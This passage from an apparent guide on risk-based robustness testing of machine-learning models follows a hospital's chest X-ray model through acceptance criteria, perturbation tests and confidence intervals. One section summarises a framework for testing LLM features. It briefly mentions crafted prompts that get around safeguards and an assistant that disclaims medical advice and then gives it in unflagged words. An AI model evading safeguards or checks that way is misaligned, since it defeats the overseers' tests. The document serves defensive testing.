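Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, describe how to get from one to the other. Their main example is a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian crossing:

1. **System hazard.** The car may fail to notice someone on the crossing and hit them.
2. **Safety requirement.** When the car is 50 metres away, its object detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position.
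3. **Model requirement.** Any box the model draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole person.
4. **Performance requirements.** The model must locate the pedestrian to within 5 pixels in each video frame, and detect people in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93.
5. **Robustness requirements.** The model must perform as required across the defined range of lighting, and must identify people whatever their pose.

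Performance requirements specify how well the model must perform, and robustness requirements specify the range of conditions in which it must maintain that performance. Hawkins and colleagues want at least one verification activity for every requirement, so a team that has measured only ordinary accuracy still has to verify the robustness requirements.

Each step can lose part of the original hazard. A model that never draws a box satisfies the 10% rule, which applies only to the boxes it draws. The accuracy requirement may not catch this either. If 5% of frames contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone is right on 95% of frames. Sensitivity would be a better metric because it counts only the frames with people in them. The lighting requirement also cannot be tested until someone adds the range of light levels to the operating conditions.

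To catch such gaps, Hawkins and colleagues suggest having experts review the requirements, or simulating a system that meets them and checking what happens. For example, a simulated car that met the box rule by drawing no boxes would soon hit someone, which would reveal the gap in the rule.

The metric also has to count the errors that cause the harm. Soliman (2026), in *Acquisition state behaves as a structured, measurable variable governing lung-nodule AI*, compared pairs of CT images made from the same scan with different sharpness settings. The AI's confidence in detecting nodules (small growths in the lung) hardly changed, so a test of detection would have shown no problem. But the measured size changed enough to move 8 of 155 nodules across a threshold doctors use to decide on follow-up.

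### Realistic scenarios and mathematical distances

A robustness requirement still needs a list of conditions. Xian and colleagues propose a robustness specification that lists the most important scenarios for a task. Each scenario should pair something that degrades the input with the performance the model must maintain despite it.

One example is a chatbot that handles requests for over-the-counter medicines. Its specification covers conversations of up to 12 turns, specialised vocabulary, drug combinations and dosage limits, harmful interactions, patient history, and stock availability. It also includes paraphrases, typos, off-topic requests, and drugs that do not exist. The chatbot may refuse to help if a patient gives too little information, and it must refuse requests for prescription drugs.

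Xian and colleagues contrast this approach with tests that search for failures within a fixed distance of an original input. For text, the usual measure is edit distance, the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one version into another. Changing "20 mg" to "200 mg" takes one edit but changes the correct answer. Rewording a question about ibuprofen might take forty edits and leave the correct answer the same. A test limited to three edits would therefore include the dose change but exclude the rewording.

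Images have a similar problem. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a mathematical proof may show that a model's answer for one picture stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 0.06. Such a proof is little help in predicting how well the model will work in rain.

Distance-bounded tests have an important advantage because a proof covers every change within the limit, including changes nobody thought of, while scenario tests cover only what the specification lists. Attackers also have no reason to restrict themselves to realistic typos. The two kinds of test overlap, and a sensible team would use realistic scenarios for natural changes and add a distance-bounded search where an attack ranks as a high risk.

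The chatbot specification is also unfinished, since it describes the scenarios as "extensively tested" but gives no pass marks. To test the missing-information scenario, for example, a tester could delete the patient's age or current medicines from 100 complete requests and count how often the chatbot asks for the missing detail or refuses. The tester should also run the complete requests, because a chatbot that refuses every request would get a perfect score on the incomplete ones.

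Few developers of biomedical models seem to test this way. The review by Xian and colleagues found no robustness assessment for 31.4% of models. The most common evidence, for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. Only 9.8% had been tested on data from outside sites, 5.9% on data with a known shift and 3.9% on synthetic data.

Consistent performance across datasets is weak evidence of robustness because testers usually don't know how the datasets differ. If three X-ray datasets all come from the same make of scanner, a model can do equally well on all three and still fail on images from another make.

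### Features built on language models

Adding a language model to software creates risks that image tests do not cover, such as invented facts and private data in answers. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, sorts these risks into six categories and matches each category with tests. The paper's examples come from an assistant that answers questions about a clinical research platform.

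| Risk | Example of a failure | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors and omissions | The answer leaves out a required step | Questions with reference answers from experts |
| Harmful or out-of-scope advice | The assistant comments on treatment when it should only explain the software | Prompts that it should refuse or redirect |
| Privacy and security | It repeats a patient identifier | Made-up identifiers planted in the data, followed by attempts to extract them |
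| Bias | Large academic centres get fuller guidance than small sites | Pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention |
| Instability after changes | Refusals weaken after a model update | A fixed set of tests, repeated after every change |
| Attacks and misuse | A crafted prompt gets around the safeguards | Open-ended attacks, with successful ones added to the fixed set |

Zhou also divides the software into three layers, which are the safeguards, the part that builds prompts and retrieves documents, and the surrounding application. A tester can then aim each test at the layer most likely to cause the failure. For instance, if the assistant gives an outdated answer, checking which documents it retrieved can show whether the search or the model caused the error.

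Zhou suggests checking automatically for refusal phrases and forbidden keywords, but an assistant can say that it cannot give medical advice and then give some in words that aren't on the list. The same prompt can also produce different answers, so a specification should state how many times to run it and whether one bad answer counts as a failure.

The framework sets no metrics or thresholds, so teams may interpret it inconsistently, as Zhou acknowledges. Nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a separate pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. That pilot informed IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore.

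### Setting the acceptance criterion

EU law will require providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds before testing, but does not specify what those thresholds should be. Hawkins and colleagues list three sources for thresholds: the performance of an existing system, safety standards, and the judgement of experts and users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recommends setting the criteria before the risk assessment and stating the basis for how much risk is tolerable.

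Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an example from aviation. A system warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The camera supplies 12 images in the time available, and the system confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of them. It therefore fails if the model misses the sign in 7 or more. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, then

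$$\Pr(\text{no warning})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This probability reaches the limit of 0.0002 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai chooses 0.1 to leave a margin, so the model needs a sensitivity of at least 90% on single images.

The calculation assumes that the model's errors on the 12 images are independent, but glare that hides the sign in one image probably hides it in the next one too. If all 12 results were always the same, a model that misses 10% of images would also miss 10% of signs, which is 500 times the limit. Pai accepts that the images are not independent and says the team must verify the finished system without that assumption. Detecting the sign in 90% of images is therefore a reasonable design target, but reaching it does not prove that the warnings work. Pai also leaves robustness to future work, but suggests dividing the tolerable miss rate between ordinary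 errors and errors caused by abnormal inputs.

The hospital can do a simpler calculation. Suppose its senior doctors will accept at most 12 extra missed cases a year from the new scanner and motion blur combined. These conditions affect 30% of images, or about 300 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs. Twelve in 300 is 4%, so sensitivity under these conditions can fall by at most 4 percentage points, from 94% to 90%. The hospital therefore requires at least 90% sensitivity in each condition it tests.

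Using the same percentage for both conditions is simple, but it allows more harm from the more common one. At exactly 90%, the new scanner would cause 4 extra missed cases and motion blur would cause 8, because blur is twice as common. To allow 6 from each, the hospital would need to set 88% for the scanner and 91% for blur.

The doctors may not be justified in accepting a lower figure just because a radiologist reads every X-ray, since blur that hides a collapsed lung from the model may hide it from the radiologist too. The same problem can arise when carmakers apply the standard ISO 21448. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the standard breaks an acceptance criterion into exposure to a dangerous situation, whether anyone can control it, and how severe the result is. It also warns that the calculation may be invalid if it ignores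 links between these parts.

A minimum sensitivity is not enough by itself, because anyone can meet it by lowering the cut-off and flagging more patients. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) recommends asking how many missed cases and how many false alarms would be acceptable among 100 patients. In one of its examples, about 35 in 100 children with sore throats have a bacterial infection that needs antibiotics. At least 60 of the 100 were receiving antibiotics at the time, and the researchers wanted to reduce that to at most 40. A sensitivity of 85% means treating about 30 of the 35 infected children, which leaves room for 10 unnecessary prescriptions among the other 65. Specificity therefore has to be about 85% as well.

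Official targets also pair a minimum sensitivity with a minimum specificity. According to *Diagnostic accuracy of active pulmonary tuberculosis screening during detention admission*, a WHO meeting in 2014 asked for at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity from a tuberculosis screening test. WHO (2025) has since updated its targets, partly because screening technology has improved. The hospital keeps its cut-off fixed during the tests so that nobody can reach 90% sensitivity by flagging more images, but in real use it would also need a limit on false alarms. It should also decide in advance whether the measured sensitivity or the lower end of its confidence interval has to reach 90%.

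### Matching the strength to the field

An acceptance criterion means little if the test condition is much milder or harsher than the real one. Where possible, testers should base the strength of a perturbation on measurements from where the model will be used. *Robustness of Transformer-Based Fluence Map Prediction Under Clinically Realistic Perturbations* (2026) tests a radiotherapy planning model. The tests shift the images by 3 to 5 millimetres and rotate them by 2 to 5 degrees to approximate the errors that remain after staff position a patient.

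Benchmarks often choose perturbation strengths differently from a test specification based on a ranked risk. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) adjusts each perturbation until the altered image has a set similarity score with the original. This puts blur, noise and compression on a common scale, which is useful for comparing models. But a hospital can't tell from the score how often that amount of blur occurs in practice.

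A team should test several strengths on its own task, not only the strongest realistic one. *Evaluating the Impact of Radiographic Noise on Chest X-ray Semantic Segmentation* (2025) covers noise from realistic low-dose X-rays up to the highest levels seen in clinics, and finds that performance did not fall steadily as noise increased. Models that outlined the lungs were very vulnerable to noise, while those that outlined the heart were robust.

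Sometimes a simulation can't match the real change at any strength. When Soliman simulated the change in CT sharpness, the measured size of nodules shifted by about 1 millimetre, compared with 0.27 millimetres in the real pairs. But the simulation altered the fine texture of the images only about an eighth as much as the real change did. Weakening the simulation would correct the size shift but make the texture even less realistic. The study used only one detection model, but it gives the hospital a good reason to test the new scanner on real images instead of adjusting the contrast of old ones.

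### Testing whatever the tool can change

A common mistake is to start from the available software instead of the ranked list. The basic set in *MedFM-Robust* has 12 perturbations, including salt-and-pepper noise, pixelation and rotation. A hospital could run all 12 in a day, but only motion blur would correspond directly to a risk on its list. The contrast test would be at best a rough substitute for testing the most important risk, the new scanner.

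Even an artificial distortion named after a real condition may be a poor substitute for it. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene on both artificial distortions and photographs taken in bad conditions. Average performance under 15 artificial distortions correlated well with performance on the real photographs (0.759, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The correlation was 0.867 for snow but only 0.349 for fog, and changes in brightness predicted performance at night even less well (0.270). Artificial frost (0.680) predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did.

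Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial distortions are, overall, a reliable substitute for photographs of real bad weather. That may be reasonable for comparing models in general, but not for a team whose main risk is fog. A high correlation also shows only that models that do well on the artificial images tend to do well on the real ones, so a model with 90% accuracy in artificial snow may not reach 90% in real snow.

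To catch this mistake, a team can list all its tests and ranked risks in one table, matching each test to the risk it covers. The team should drop any test without a matching risk or explain why it is there, and it needs a written reason for leaving any risk untested.

### Dividing the test budget

A risk's rank should determine how much evidence a team collects. Zhou recommends extensive tests for features that influence clinical work or handle sensitive data, and lighter tests for a feature that only rephrases documentation. The same principle can apply to updates, with the team running the full set of tests when it switches to a new model supplier and only part of the set after a small change to a prompt.

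The hospital can afford to collect 400 positive X-rays, meaning ones that show a collapsed lung, with confirmed diagnoses. If it divided them in proportion to expected missed cases, the new scanner would get 221, motion blur 133, wrong cropping 44 and tampering 2. Two images would reveal almost nothing about tampering. The ranges for the scanner and blur also overlap too much to justify giving one far more images than the other. The hospital therefore gives each of them 200 and finds cheaper ways to deal with the rest:

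| Risk | Condition and data | Sample | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A. New scanner vendor** | Real X-rays from the same scanner model at another hospital | 200 positive images | At least 90% sensitivity |
| **B. Motion blur** | Real blurred X-rays from the hospital's archive | 200 positive images | At least 90% sensitivity |
| **C. Wrong cropping** | Copies of old positive X-rays with part of a lung cut off | A few dozen altered copies | The model flags, or the automatic check stops, at least 90% |
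| **D. Deliberate tampering** | No test | None | Written reason instead |

The hospital has to borrow the images for A because it wants the result before its own new scanners go into use. Even afterwards, collecting 200 positive X-rays would take two years, since the new scanners will produce only about 100 a year. Borrowed images come from different patients, so the hospital should also ask for some from the other site's older scanners. If the model does badly on both sets, the scanner may not be the cause.

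For B, 200 is about as many positive blurred X-rays as the hospital takes in a year. Staff must select them by confirmed diagnosis, not by the model's flags, because a set of flagged images would contain no missed cases. They should also choose X-rays that radiographers accepted as good enough, since the model receives those in practice. Hawkins and colleagues add that developers should not see the test data, or they may fix the model's errors on those particular images without solving the general problem.

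Two hundred images can reveal a large drop in sensitivity, but they are too few to settle a close result. In an example by Korevaar and colleagues, a study needs 179 patients with the disease to show that sensitivity is at least 85% when researchers expect it to be 92%. The hospital expects 91% under motion blur, only one point above its threshold, so the same calculation gives about 7,400 positive images, or 37 years of blurred X-rays. The hospital should know this before it starts testing, so it can plan for a close result.

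The test for C takes little work because staff can make the altered copies in an afternoon. It covers the model together with the automatic check that the hospital has already decided to add, because an image that the automatic check stops will not wait unnoticed in the queue.

The written reason for D is that the hospital has no record of tampering to base a realistic test on, and that random alterations would not show what a skilled attacker could do. Controlling access to the archive would reduce the risk however the model behaves. The security officer signs the entry and reviews it whenever the hospital rescores the risk. Without a test, the hospital cannot claim that the model is robust to tampering.

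## Running the tests and reading the results

Once the hospital has its test specifications, someone has to run the model on the images and interpret the results. Awadid and Robert describe a procedure for this in *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*. The procedure comes from Confiance.ai, a research programme with French government funding.

### The Confiance.ai procedure

The procedure needs a requirement in a particular form: the largest change in the model's behaviour that the team will tolerate at a stated strength of perturbation. For example, the hospital could require that sensitivity fall by no more than 4 percentage points when a program blurs ordinary X-rays by 3 pixels. The team then takes these steps:

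1. Gather the inputs, including the type of problem, the type of data and the perturbation.
2. Choose a tool that can apply this perturbation to this kind of data.
3. Alter the test set, run the model on it and measure performance with metrics chosen in advance.
4. Compare the result with the model's nominal behaviour, meaning its performance on the unaltered test set.
5. If the difference is within the limit, report that the model meets the requirement. If it is slightly over, lower the strength of the perturbation and test again until the difference is within the limit. If it is far over, report the result and stop.

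The programme supplies seven software components, most of which distort images or recordings and measure the effect. One, AIMOS, links each distortion to a physical cause, such as blur to a vibrating camera or missing columns of pixels to a failing sensor. This helps a team match a test to a hazard, although the hospital's blur comes from patients moving rather than a vibrating camera.

Companies have tried the procedure on weld inspection, demand forecasting and visual inspection in factories. The results are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether it finds problems that other tests would miss.

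A limit on the fall in performance is also not enough if performance was poor to begin with. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) tested a model that detects lung nodules in CT scans. On the original scans, it found 57 of 126 nodules (45.2%). With noise added to simulate a quarter of the radiation dose, it found 52 (41.3%). The model would therefore meet a 4-point limit while missing more than half the nodules. Thicker image slices reduced performance much more, and with 5-millimetre slices the model found only 33 nodules. The hospital avoids this problem by requiring a minimum sensitivity of 90%, whatever the starting point.

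### After a narrow failure

Suppose the hospital blurs its X-rays by 3 pixels and sensitivity falls by 5 points, one more than the limit. When it lowers the blur to 2 pixels, sensitivity falls by only 3 points. The hospital now knows roughly how much blur the model can tolerate, but the model still failed the 3-pixel requirement. The correct entry is "failed at 3 pixels, passed at 2". Awadid and Robert do not specify which verdict to record after the later runs, so a hurried team could report only the final pass.

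The hospital could use the 2-pixel result to change its operating conditions, for instance by rejecting any X-ray with more blur than that. This would be a new requirement, so somebody with the authority to approve it would need to know how many patients would need a second X-ray. The hospital would also have to test the requirement on fresh images. *ProCerDCL* (2026), which presents a method for checking models after a compiler has optimised them, explains that if testers choose a condition because of earlier results, the error bounds hold only for new samples.

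Lowering the strength until the model passes can also miss failures under even milder conditions, because performance does not always decline steadily as a perturbation gets stronger. Awadid and Robert mention the alternative of continuing down to almost no perturbation whatever the results. This is usually better, since altered images take little effort to produce. A run at zero strength also checks the test itself. If sensitivity is well below 94% when the program adds no blur, something else is wrong, such as the way the program saves the images.

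The advice to stop testing after a large failure seems mistaken. A team that stops there cannot tell whether the model fails only under extreme blur or under almost any blur, and these problems need different remedies. The procedure also doesn't define "slightly" or "significantly" over the limit, so the team should set numeric thresholds for both before the test.

### What different tests establish

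The ISO/IEC 24029 standards cover the wider choice of methods. Part 1 (ISO, 2021) is an overview, and part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof. Part 3 covers statistical methods. ISO's catalogue lists it as under development, so the draft text (ISO, 2025) could still change. The vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to an ISO project record.

The main methods differ in what a good result establishes:

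| Method | What a good result establishes | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation test | The model copes with an artificial change at the strengths tested | Cheap, but the change may not resemble the real one |
| Data from a real new setting | The model copes with everything that differs there, taken together | Collecting images and confirming diagnoses |
| Statistical estimate | Failures are rarer than a stated rate for one stated distribution of inputs | Often thousands of runs, and rare failures remain possible |
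| Formal verification | No failure exists within a stated limit around an input | Computing time, expertise and an exact description of the change |

A perturbation test isolates causes well because each altered image differs from its original in only one way. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) found in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* that tests of models for tissue images rarely link a change in performance to a measurable property of the stain. Their protocol starts from reference staining conditions and simulates changes towards known, measurable targets.

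Data from a new setting are more realistic, but they make the cause of a failure harder to find. Under the ISO draft, two separate datasets that a team compares should differ mainly in the condition being tested. The hospital's borrowed X-rays for hazard A meet this criterion only if the hospital compares them with images from the other site's older scanners.

To estimate a failure rate statistically, a program draws many random variations of an input and counts the failures. If none of $n$ independent draws fails, the team can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 blurred versions of an X-ray causes a miss therefore takes about 3,000 runs without a failure. A computer can do this quickly, but the result applies only to blur drawn from the same distribution. *ProCerDCL* points out that a positive verdict still permits rare violations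 and does not imply worst-case robustness. A failed attack is also weak evidence, since *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that it does not imply robustness.

Formal verification can rule out those rare failures. In an example from part 2, a network correctly classifies a picture as a car, and a verification tool tries to prove that the network gives the same answer for every rotation within 5 degrees. The tool returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion. A proof holds only for that one picture, so the hospital would need a separate one for each X-ray. It could not use this method for the new scanner without a mathematical description of how the scanner changes an image.

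Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the competition allows up to six hours of computing per benchmark, which could mean 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. At that rate, checking 200 X-rays would take 12 hours, which a hospital could manage. Network size may be a bigger obstacle than computing time. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that its verification method handles only networks smaller than popular designs such as DenseNet, and one of the chest X-ray models that Chapagai and colleagues tested was a DenseNet. However, the competition's benchmarks include a larger image network, VGG-16, so size alone does not rule out an attempt.

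Even a proof may not describe the running program exactly, because computers round numbers. In earlier competitions, one tool could prove a property while another found a counterexample that counted only because the organisers allowed a small numerical tolerance. Under the 2026 rules, such a counterexample no longer counts against another tool's proof. Outside competitions, the ISO draft recommends checking robustness again when a model moves to hardware or software that calculates differently.

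### PathoROB and the hospital's fingerprint

Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue samples in slightly different ways, and a pathology model can learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the disease. Ordinary tests could easily miss this failure. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) found it in existing models and introduced a benchmark, PathoROB, to measure it. The journal version appeared in June 2026.

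The benchmark contains about 100,000 small image patches from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as normal tissue and tumours. The researchers balanced the sets to separate the effects of the centre from those of the biology. They ran 20 foundation models on the patches and examined each model's internal representation, the list of numbers it computes for an image. From these they calculated a robustness index. According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), the index measures how far biology outweighs the medical centre in determining which images the model represents as similar.

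None of the 20 models was fully robust, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports robustness scores from 0.463 to 0.877. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the study, the hospital of origin could be identified from the models' representations with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital that the model associated with healthy tissue. This shortcut could have raised the model's score in a test on more images from the same hospitals.

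However, the index does not count wrong diagnoses. A model may clearly represent which hospital a sample came from and still diagnose most samples correctly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that extra training raised the average index of every model tested, by between 0.048 and 0.366, while their ability to separate tissue classes in the same benchmark changed comparatively little.

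*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports more encouraging results. It tested seven models on soft tissue tumours in experiments that varied staining and scanning under controlled conditions. Several held up well, particularly when their training included a few slides with varied stains. These results are compatible with PathoROB's, because the medical centres in PathoROB also differ in surgical technique and laboratory procedure. A hospital that tested only for stain and scanner variation might therefore miss failures on samples from elsewhere.

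### How many images settle the question

The other hospital sends the X-rays for hazard A in batches. The first batch has 50 images that show a collapsed lung, and the model flags 42 of them, or 84%. That is below the required 90%, but with only 50 images, the gap could be due to chance.

A confidence interval shows how much luck could matter. The simplest formula works badly for small samples and for results near 0 or 100%. As *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) explains, its interval shrinks to nothing when every trial succeeds, as if 50 successes out of 50 proved perfection. That paper and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommend or describe the Wilson interval for such cases:

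$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured sensitivity, $n$ is the number of positive images, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 42 out of 50, the interval runs from about 71% to 92%. Because the interval includes 90%, we can't tell from the first batch whether the model meets the requirement.

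The hospital decided before the test that the model passes if the whole interval is at or above 90%, fails if the whole interval is below 90%, and otherwise gets the verdict "unsettled". The number of images makes a large difference to this rule:

| Positive images | Fail | Unsettled | Pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 or fewer flagged | 41 to 49 | All 50 |
| 200 | 171 or fewer flagged | 172 to 188 | 189 or more |

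When all 200 images have arrived, the model has flagged 168. The sensitivity is still 84%, but the interval is now about 78% to 88%, so the model fails. It also fails for hazard B, where it flags 164 of the 200 blurred X-rays, or 82%, with an interval of about 76% to 87%.

The rule is strict enough that even a model that lost no sensitivity on the new scanner would flag 188 of 200 images (94%) on average, one short of a pass. The hospital could instead require only that the measured sensitivity reach 90%, but then a bad model could pass by luck. A model with a true sensitivity of 86% would flag at least 45 of 50 images about 28% of the time, but at least 180 of 200 only about 6% of the time. The ISO draft calls for comparing the measured drop in performance with the threshold but does not require an interval, so a team that follows it should add one.

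The hospital also has to test all 200 images, whatever the results of the first batch. If it checked the results after every batch and stopped at the first pass, the model would have several chances to pass by luck, and the interval would be less reliable than stated.

For wrong cropping, the specification calls for "a few dozen" altered copies. Under the same rule, the hospital needs at least 35, and the model or the automatic check has to catch every one. If both miss even one, the hospital would need more copies.

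A large test set can still contain too few positive cases to measure sensitivity precisely. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a chest X-ray model on 5,992 cases from 13 hospitals in Thailand, but only 118 of them had atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung). The model's measured sensitivity for atelectasis was 66.94%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 58% to 75%.

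The formula also assumes that the images are independent. The 126 nodules in *Beyond Benchmarks* came from only 21 scans, and a scan that is hard to read may cause several misses. The hospital should use one X-ray per patient, or the interval calculated from its 200 images will be too narrow.

### Faults that make results misleading

A badly designed test can mislead even when its interval is narrow. *Hazards in Deep Learning Testing* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) examined 30 influential papers on testing neural networks, published from 2018 to 2022, and identified ten common faults. Every paper dealt inadequately with at least three of them. Some of the faults, such as testing a new method only on outdated models, mainly concern researchers, but others could mislead any team that tests its own model.

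Data leakage, in which information from the test gets into the training, can make a model look more robust than it is. Suppose a hospital blurs some X-rays, retrains its model on them and then tests it on other blurred versions of the same X-rays. The model has already learned from those patients' images, so its score will probably be too high. When Ghamizi and colleagues made this kind of mistake on purpose, one image classifier's accuracy under attack appeared to be 62.7%, but it was 50.4% on independent images.

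Weak attacks also make a model look more robust than it is. In the same experiments, a retrained classifier got 67.9% of images right under a simple attack but only 23.8% under a much stronger one. The higher figure reflects the weakness of the attack as much as the robustness of the model, so it is misleading when reported alone.

Retraining results can also mislead, because a model may improve simply from training for longer. One ordinary classifier's accuracy on distorted images rose from 57.5% to 70.4% after more training on its original data. When the researchers replaced part of that data with inputs chosen by a popular testing metric, accuracy rose only to 62.9%. Without the 70.4% result for comparison, the rise to 62.9% would have made the metric seem helpful.

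Sixteen of the 30 papers used unsuitable metrics. Some counted the failures found, which anyone can increase by making near-copies of a single failure. In medical studies, AUROC can mislead in a less obvious way, because it scores how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones across all cut-offs. The model that found fewer than 1% of edema cases in the study by Chapagai and colleagues still had an AUROC above 0.82. In the Thai study, the AUROC for atelectasis was 0.983, although the model missed about a third of the cases. Patients depend on the flags, so the hospital has to measure sensitivity at the cut-off it uses.

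The reference labels can also differ between sites. One of Chapagai and colleagues' models had an average AUROC of 0.829 at its original hospital and 0.893 on images from a new source. The researchers suggest that the new labels were cleaner because they came from agreement between readers, whereas software had extracted the original labels from written reports. An apparent gain or loss at a new hospital may therefore come partly from the labels.

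Finally, the test has to process the images in the same way as the working system. *(Be Cautious!) Bio-Foundation Models Are Not Yet Robust to Biologically Plausible Perturbations*, a 2026 conference paper, describes 2,128 experiments on 11 biological foundation models. Most of the models were vulnerable to small errors in the data and to routine choices in preparing it. If the hospital's testers load the borrowed X-rays directly into the model, skipping the archive and the cropping program, they are not testing the system that will be used for patients.

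### Ordering test inputs

Despite its name, *RiskBlend* (Srinivasan and Raphael, 2026) ranks individual test cases rather than risks. It is designed for model updates, when the new version may get cases wrong that the old one got right. Running both versions takes little effort, but a doctor may need 10 to 15 minutes per case to determine which answers are correct. At 10 minutes each, 1,000 cases would take about 167 hours, so it helps to check the most suspicious ones first.

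RiskBlend gives each case a score based on four signals:

- how close it is to cases that the update is already known to have broken
- how much the predicted probability has changed
- whether the prediction has crossed the cut-off or moved near it
- how much the most similar training examples have changed

The method learns how much weight to give each signal from a separate set of cases with known answers. Srinivasan and Raphael then measure how early the new errors appear in the ordering. If $n$ cases contain $m$ new errors at positions $T_1,\dots,T_m$, the score is

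$$\text{APFD}=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m}T_i}{nm}+\frac{1}{2n}.$$

For example, if 1,000 cases contain ten new errors and their average position is 50, the score is about 0.95. A random order scores about 0.5. RiskBlend averaged between 0.86 and 0.96 on four datasets, including one on hospital readmissions, and beat the other methods in all 80 combinations of dataset, type of update and classifier.

These are strong results, but the data were tables, not images, and the researchers created the updates artificially. The paper also overstates the size of the experiment, reporting 1,200 configurations per dataset when four types of update, five classifiers and 15 repetitions make only 300.

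RiskBlend scores cannot replace the hospital's ranked list because they do not account for harm. A new false alarm counts as much as a newly missed collapsed lung. The hospital also should not calculate sensitivity from the cases at the top of the ordering. Suppose the model misses 60 of 1,000 collapsed lungs, and the ordering puts 40 of those misses among the first 200. From those 200 cases, the hospital would measure a sensitivity of 80% when the true figure is 94%. It needs a random sample to estimate how often the model fails, but it can use the ordering to find failures quickly.

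### What the stage hands over

For each risk on the ranked list, the testers should hand over the result, its interval, the verdict, the conditions the test covered and the conditions it did not. They should also record the model version, the cut-off, the date and the source of the images. The hospital's record looks like this:

| Risk | Result and 95% interval | Verdict | Covered | Not covered |
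|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A. New scanner vendor** | 168 of 200, 84% (78–88%) | **Fail** | One scanner model at another hospital | The hospital's own patients, the vendor's other scanner models, false alarms |
| **B. Motion blur** | 164 of 200, 82% (76–87%) | **Fail** | Blurred X-rays from the existing scanners that radiographers accepted | Blur on the new scanners, false alarms |
| **C. Wrong cropping** | None yet | **Open** | Nothing | Everything, until the automatic check is ready to test |
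| **D. Deliberate tampering** | No test | **No claim** | Nothing | All tampering |

The results for A and B are too close to show which condition lowers sensitivity more, but both failures mean the hospital has to revisit its ranking. It also cannot attribute the failure for A to the new scanner until it has results from the older ones.

False alarms appear in the last column because both test sets contain only X-rays with a collapsed lung. The hospital could easily measure them, since X-rays without a collapsed lung are far more common.

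The lack of a test on blurred X-rays from the new scanners is a more serious gap. The ISO draft requires teams to test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as each one separately. If blur is as common on the new scanners as on the old ones, about 2% of the hospital's X-rays will have both problems, including about 20 a year that show a collapsed lung. The model might do much worse on those images than it did in either test.

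## Using test results to revise the hazards and the ranking

The hospital ranked its risks by guessing how far each condition would lower the model's sensitivity, and it now has measurements for two of them. On X-rays from the new scanner (hazard A), sensitivity was 10 percentage points below the usual 94%. The head of radiology had guessed exactly that, so A still costs about 10 extra missed cases a year. Under motion blur (hazard B), sensitivity fell by 12 points, but the lead radiographer had guessed 3. Blur affects 20% of images, so its cost rises from 6 extra missed cases a year to

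$$1{,}000\times0.20\times0.12=24.$$

Motion blur therefore now ranks first, mainly because it is twice as common as the new scanner. Based on the test intervals, the loss is 14 to 36 cases from blur and 6 to 16 from the scanner. These ranges barely overlap, so the new order is probably right.

### The circular problem

A team that goes through the stages once, in order, has a circular problem. To rank the risks, it needs to know how badly the model fails under each hazard. Only testing can show that, but the team uses the ranking to decide what to test.

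If the hospital could have run only one test, it would have tested the new scanner, found the drop it expected and probably concluded that its guesses were good. Motion blur would have kept its score of 6, although it was the larger risk.

Underestimates of risk also last longer than overestimates, because a team that overrates a risk tests it and discovers the mistake, while a team that underrates one may never run the test that would correct the score. Felderer and Schieferdecker advise teams to reassess risks after testing, either on a schedule or when results differ from the scores, but reassessment cannot correct the score of a risk that nobody tested.

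*Risk-based Security Assessment and Testing Methodologies* (2016), a guide from the European standards body ETSI, describes how to use risk scores to guide security tests and then use the test results to revise the scores. The idea is sensible, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Erdogan, Li and colleagues surveyed methods that combine risk analysis with testing and found that most had not been evaluated.

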